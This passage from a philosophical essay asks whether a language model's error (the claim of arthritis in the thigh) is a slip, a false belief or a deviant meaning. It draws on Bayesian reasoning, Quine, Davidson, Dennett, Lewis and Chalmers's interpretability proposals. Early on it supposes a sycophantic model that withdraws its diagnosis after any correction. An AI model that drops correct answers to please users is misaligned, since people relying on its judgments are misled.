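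Now suppose the model is sycophantic and would withdraw its diagnosis after any correction with a probability of 0.9, whatever kind of error it had made. The products become 0.504, 0.504 and 0.036, so false belief and deviant meaning tie at about 48 percent each, and a slip has about 3 percent. The withdrawal makes no difference to the result because it multiplies all three by 0.9.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the observations are independent once we know the kind of error. If the error was a slip, this means that repeating it doesn't make the model any more likely to draw conclusions from it. That may well be false, especially if the model can see its earlier diagnosis while it draws the conclusions. If a repeated slip carried over into the conclusions 70 percent of the time instead of 20, the probability of a slip would rise from 5 to 14 percent, and the probability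 of a false belief would fall to 67 percent.

The mistake is worse when an interpreter counts the same test many times. In the example, each repetition is four times as likely under a false belief as under a slip, so five independent repetitions would favor a false belief by 1,024 to 1. But if the wording of the question triggers the slip every time, the last four repetitions add almost no evidence, so it is better to vary the test than to repeat it.

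Bayes' rule also divides all the probability among the listed explanations, so one of them will get a high probability even if the model has no single concept of arthritis.

### Is there a fact to find?

A result of 74 percent seems to be the probability of a fact the interpreter hasn't fully uncovered. Quine denied that there is always such a fact about meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his argument with two translators who hear "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. One translates it as "rabbit" and the other as "undetached rabbit part", such as an ear still on the rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so both translations fit everything the speakers say.

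The translators could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to show that "gavagai" means a whole rabbit. But the expression they translated as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then a yes would also fit if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

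This example doesn't affect the classification of errors, because both translations make the same sentences true. A speaker who calls an owl "gavagai" is wrong under either translation. But Quine also argued that rival translations of a whole sentence can differ in truth value. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation stays open even after we settle all the facts about nature. His reply depends on his view that observable behavior contains all the facts about meaning.

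Davidson's example of indeterminacy is closer to the thigh case. Someone calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter could take her to mean green by "blue" and to believe, truly, that emeralds are green, or to mean blue and to believe, falsely, that they are blue. Davidson thinks either choice works if the interpreter applies it consistently, and no fact makes one of them the right one.

More evidence should decide this case. If she also calls grass "blue", and puts emeralds with grass when she sorts things by color, she evidently sees the color correctly and uses the word differently. An interpreter who kept the ordinary meaning would have to say that she was wrong about the color of every green thing, and couldn't easily explain why she sorts them so well. The two interpretations would remain equally good only if her behavior were less consistent. For example, she might call emeralds and limes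 "blue" but grass "green", and sort them differently from day to day.

Davidson regards such ties as harmless. He compares them to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, where 32 degrees on one scale and 0 on the other describe the same temperature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes meaning to be the structure that rival interpretations share. The statement that a model has a false belief would then be incomplete until we say which interpretation we are using, just as "it is 32 degrees" is incomplete until we name the scale.

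The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts indeterminacy but rejects this comparison. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he imagines that Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes predict different actions. When a prediction fails, whoever made it attributes the failure to noise, meaning behavior that the interpretation doesn't try to explain. Both might predict well over the long run, and their failures might show no pattern that would help either of them improve. Dennett thinks there might then be no fact that favors one interpretation over the other.

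Dennett's example applies to slips as well as meanings. One interpreter might treat the thigh diagnosis as noise around a true belief about arthritis, while another treats it as part of a pattern of false belief. Dennett doesn't think this lets interpreters say anything they like. We should reject an interpretation if its defender has to keep attributing strange beliefs to Ella to save it, such as that the bullets in a gun were chocolates wrapped in foil. With a chatbot, researchers can restart a conversation from the same point a thousand times, which Brown and Jones can't do with Ella. A slip and a false belief should therefore remain equally good explanations less often.

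### Would all the physical facts be enough?

Davidson's interpreter works from behavior, but Lewis's has all the physical facts about Karl, including his brain and his history. Lewis asks "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how we could find out what Karl believes. A tie between interpretations that no behavior could break might disappear once we included what happens inside Karl.

Lewis accepts two limited kinds of indeterminacy. There may be several equally good ways to divide Karl's sentences into meaningful parts. There may also be several ways to balance the constraints on interpretation when no interpretation satisfies them all, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he denies that two interpretations could satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still differ about Karl's beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If someone proved that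 they could, Lewis says, that would show we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He calls this a credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument.

Lewis later added a constraint of this kind. He held that, other things being equal, words refer to more natural properties. Suppose a speaker has called only green things "green". Her behavior so far also fits the meaning "grue", which on one definition covers green things up to some future date and blue things after it. Green is more natural than grue, which counts in favor of the green reading. The constraint is useful for "green" and "rabbit", but less so for "arthritis". The medical category already contains many different conditions, so it isn't obviously much more natural than one that also includes some muscle ailments.

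The constraints may also be much weaker than Lewis hoped. *Of Mice and Madmen*, a draft paper, argues that his theory leads to "maximal indeterminacy". Because one individual barely affects the statistics of a large population, the paper argues, an interpreter could give that individual nearly any consistent set of beliefs and desires and still fit the population as well as possible. Lewis could again answer that this only shows a constraint is missing.

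Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admits that he stated the problem too individualistically, because others of Karl's kind matter too. For a chatbot, it is unclear whether those others are other chatbots or, say, the people whose writing it learned from. If they are those people, there is more reason to give the chatbot's words their ordinary meanings.

### Reading a model's thoughts

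In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes a version of Lewis's project for AI systems. Chalmers starts from computational facts, whereas Davidson starts from behavior and Lewis from physical facts. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. Researchers can know nearly all of these facts about a model, but nobody knows a human brain as completely.

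Chalmers's goal is "thought logging", in which a program would list a system's most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. The log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. Chalmers insists on whole propositions because a list of active concepts isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Likewise, "arthritis" and "thigh" would both be active whether a model had diagnosed arthritis in the thigh or had just ruled it out.

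A good log could identify some slips directly. If it recorded the judgment that muscles can't get arthritis just before the model wrote the opposite, we would have strong evidence of a slip. But Chalmers finds serious difficulties with all four current methods he considers.

In causal tracing, researchers disrupt a model's processing of "The Eiffel Tower", then restore parts of it to see which ones bring back the answer "Paris". They have used the results to edit a model to place the tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also covers only one fact at a time.

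In one experiment, researchers used probes to read the position of the pieces in the board game Othello from a model's activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different position, the model made moves that suited the new one. But researchers have to know the true position to train the probe, and the equivalent information is much harder to get outside a game.

**Sparse autoencoders** are small networks that describe a model's activity using a few active units from a very long list. One study of Claude 3 Sonnet used 34 million units, and just under half seemed to be interpretable. When researchers amplified a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude wrote about the bridge obsessively. But other bridges can also activate that unit, and most units seem to represent concepts rather than whole propositions.

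Chains of thought already consist of sentences, so they look like a log, but Chalmers thinks they are unreliable and leave out too much.

Mácha objects in *Language Without Propositions* that the whole program plays down hallucination. Chalmers does discuss wrong answers, and suggests that a model has a false belief if it consistently gives the same wrong answer. This overlooks the possibility that the model means something deviant by its words. If the model's answers vary, Chalmers suggests that it may be in the state that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing".

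A log would also have to describe the model's thoughts in some language. Anyone who writes the entry "This man has arthritis in his thigh" assumes that the model has the ordinary concept of arthritis. Externalism raises a related problem, which Chalmers illustrates with Putnam's example of water on Twin Earth. A log could include facts about the environment, or it could record only what depends on the system's internal states. Chalmers also suggests replacing "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

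In the thigh case, the description "the disease that doctors call arthritis" would make the model's claim false, while "a lasting ache in a joint or muscle" could make it true. The log's designer would need evidence for one of these descriptions before the error could be classified in the log.

### Horses, cows and the disjunction problem

The unit that responds to other bridges raises the same question as the frog's brain state that responds to flies and some bees. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logical term for a statement with "or" in it. Suppose a state becomes active whenever a horse is in view, and also when some cows are, perhaps because the light is poor. The state could mean "horse" and misrepresent those cows, or mean "horse or cow" and represent them correctly.

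The same goes for a state in a language model that responds to joint disease and to some sore muscles. Looking inside the model therefore doesn't automatically break a tie between a false belief and a deviant meaning.

Measuring how much information a state carries doesn't help either, because the amount can stay the same when something has gone wrong. *Use and usability (2026)* gives the example of someone wearing prisms that shift what they see. At first, this person may reach to the left for an object that is on the right. Yet the state of their visual system carries as much information about the object's position as it would without the prisms.

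One reply is that a state means whatever activates it under normal conditions. If only horses activate a state in good light, it means "horse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports two of Fodor's objections to this kind of reply. The state might instead mean "horse in good light", and even if it means "horse" in good light, a further explanation is needed for why it means that in the dark. For a language model, it is also unclear which conditions are normal. If they are the conditions of training, and the training text included advertisements for creams that treat arthritis of the thigh muscle, then sore muscles activated the model's "arthritis" state under normal conditions too.

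Another reply appeals to what the state is for and how it affects the rest of the system. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend studying how later parts of a model use a representation and how that use contributes to the model's success at a task. If the state leads the model to recommend treatments that help joints but do nothing for muscles, that is a reason to say it means joint disease and is wrong in the thigh case. If it leads to advice that is good for both, the wider meaning is more plausible.

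This is the most promising of these replies because researchers can test it by changing the state and watching what else changes, but it still may not give a unique answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* considers a network that almost follows a simple procedure for judging whether two shapes are the same. When it gives a wrong answer, we would naturally say that it has misrepresented the shapes, but we could also say that it has perfectly followed a more complicated procedure with the exceptions built in. To reject the second description, we have to rely on simplicity or on what the network is supposed to do.

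In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan argues that existing theories based on information or biological function can't pick out the precise contents we normally attribute to thoughts. The relations they appeal to link a mental state to cows, but also to temporary stages of cows. Quine's problem about rabbits therefore applies to thoughts too. As with rabbits, choosing one content over the other wouldn't change which sightings count as mistakes.

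An active state also isn't always a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of dogs. Dogs didn't cause the thought, but the person hasn't formed a false belief. A model given the question "Could this be arthritis?" may activate its arthritis state in the same way, before it has produced any judgment about the thigh.

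### One answer, several, or the most useful one

One response to these problems, suggested by Lewis's confidence, is to assume that each error has one right classification and keep looking for the constraint that would reveal it. This encourages interpreters to run another test before they give up. But nobody has a complete list of constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no generally accepted way to separate the causes that give a state its meaning from its other causes.

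Davidson and Dennett allow for several equally good interpretations. If all the facts about the model fitted both a false belief and a deviant meaning, no further fact would decide between them. But an inconclusive test doesn't show that all the facts fit both. In the Bayesian example, the two interpretations tied at 48 percent because the model was sycophantic, so its response to correction wasn't evidence for either one. A question about the disease that avoided the word "arthritis" might break the tie. We would have better reason to accept that the case is indeterminate if the model, in every kind of conversation, chose drugs as if the thigh were a diseased joint and exercises as if it were a sore muscle. This would resemble Lewis's compulsive thief, since each interpretation would fit only part of what the model did.

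The remaining response is to choose the interpretation that best serves a purpose. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, defend a similar approach to dividing neural networks into parts. A sparse autoencoder may find a few broad features in a model or many narrow ones, depending on how researchers set it up. Williams and colleagues reply that there may not be just one true division, although researchers often treat this variation as a sign that they haven't found it yet. They compare this to biologists studying cells, organs or whole organisms depending on what they want to explain. They would judge a division by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and change what the model does.

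In the thigh case, a hospital should count the diagnosis as false whatever the model means by it, because patients will read "arthritis" in its ordinary sense. An engineer who wants to fix the model needs to know whether it will recommend the wrong treatment, so they have more reason to separate a false belief from a deviant meaning. Both can be right, since the hospital is judging the sentence by its ordinary meaning and the engineer is explaining why the model wrote it.

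Purposes can help us choose only among interpretations that fit the evidence. If the model gives the right answer whenever it can reason first, and its treatment advice was right all along, the engineer should treat the error as a slip, even if a false belief would be more convenient to correct.
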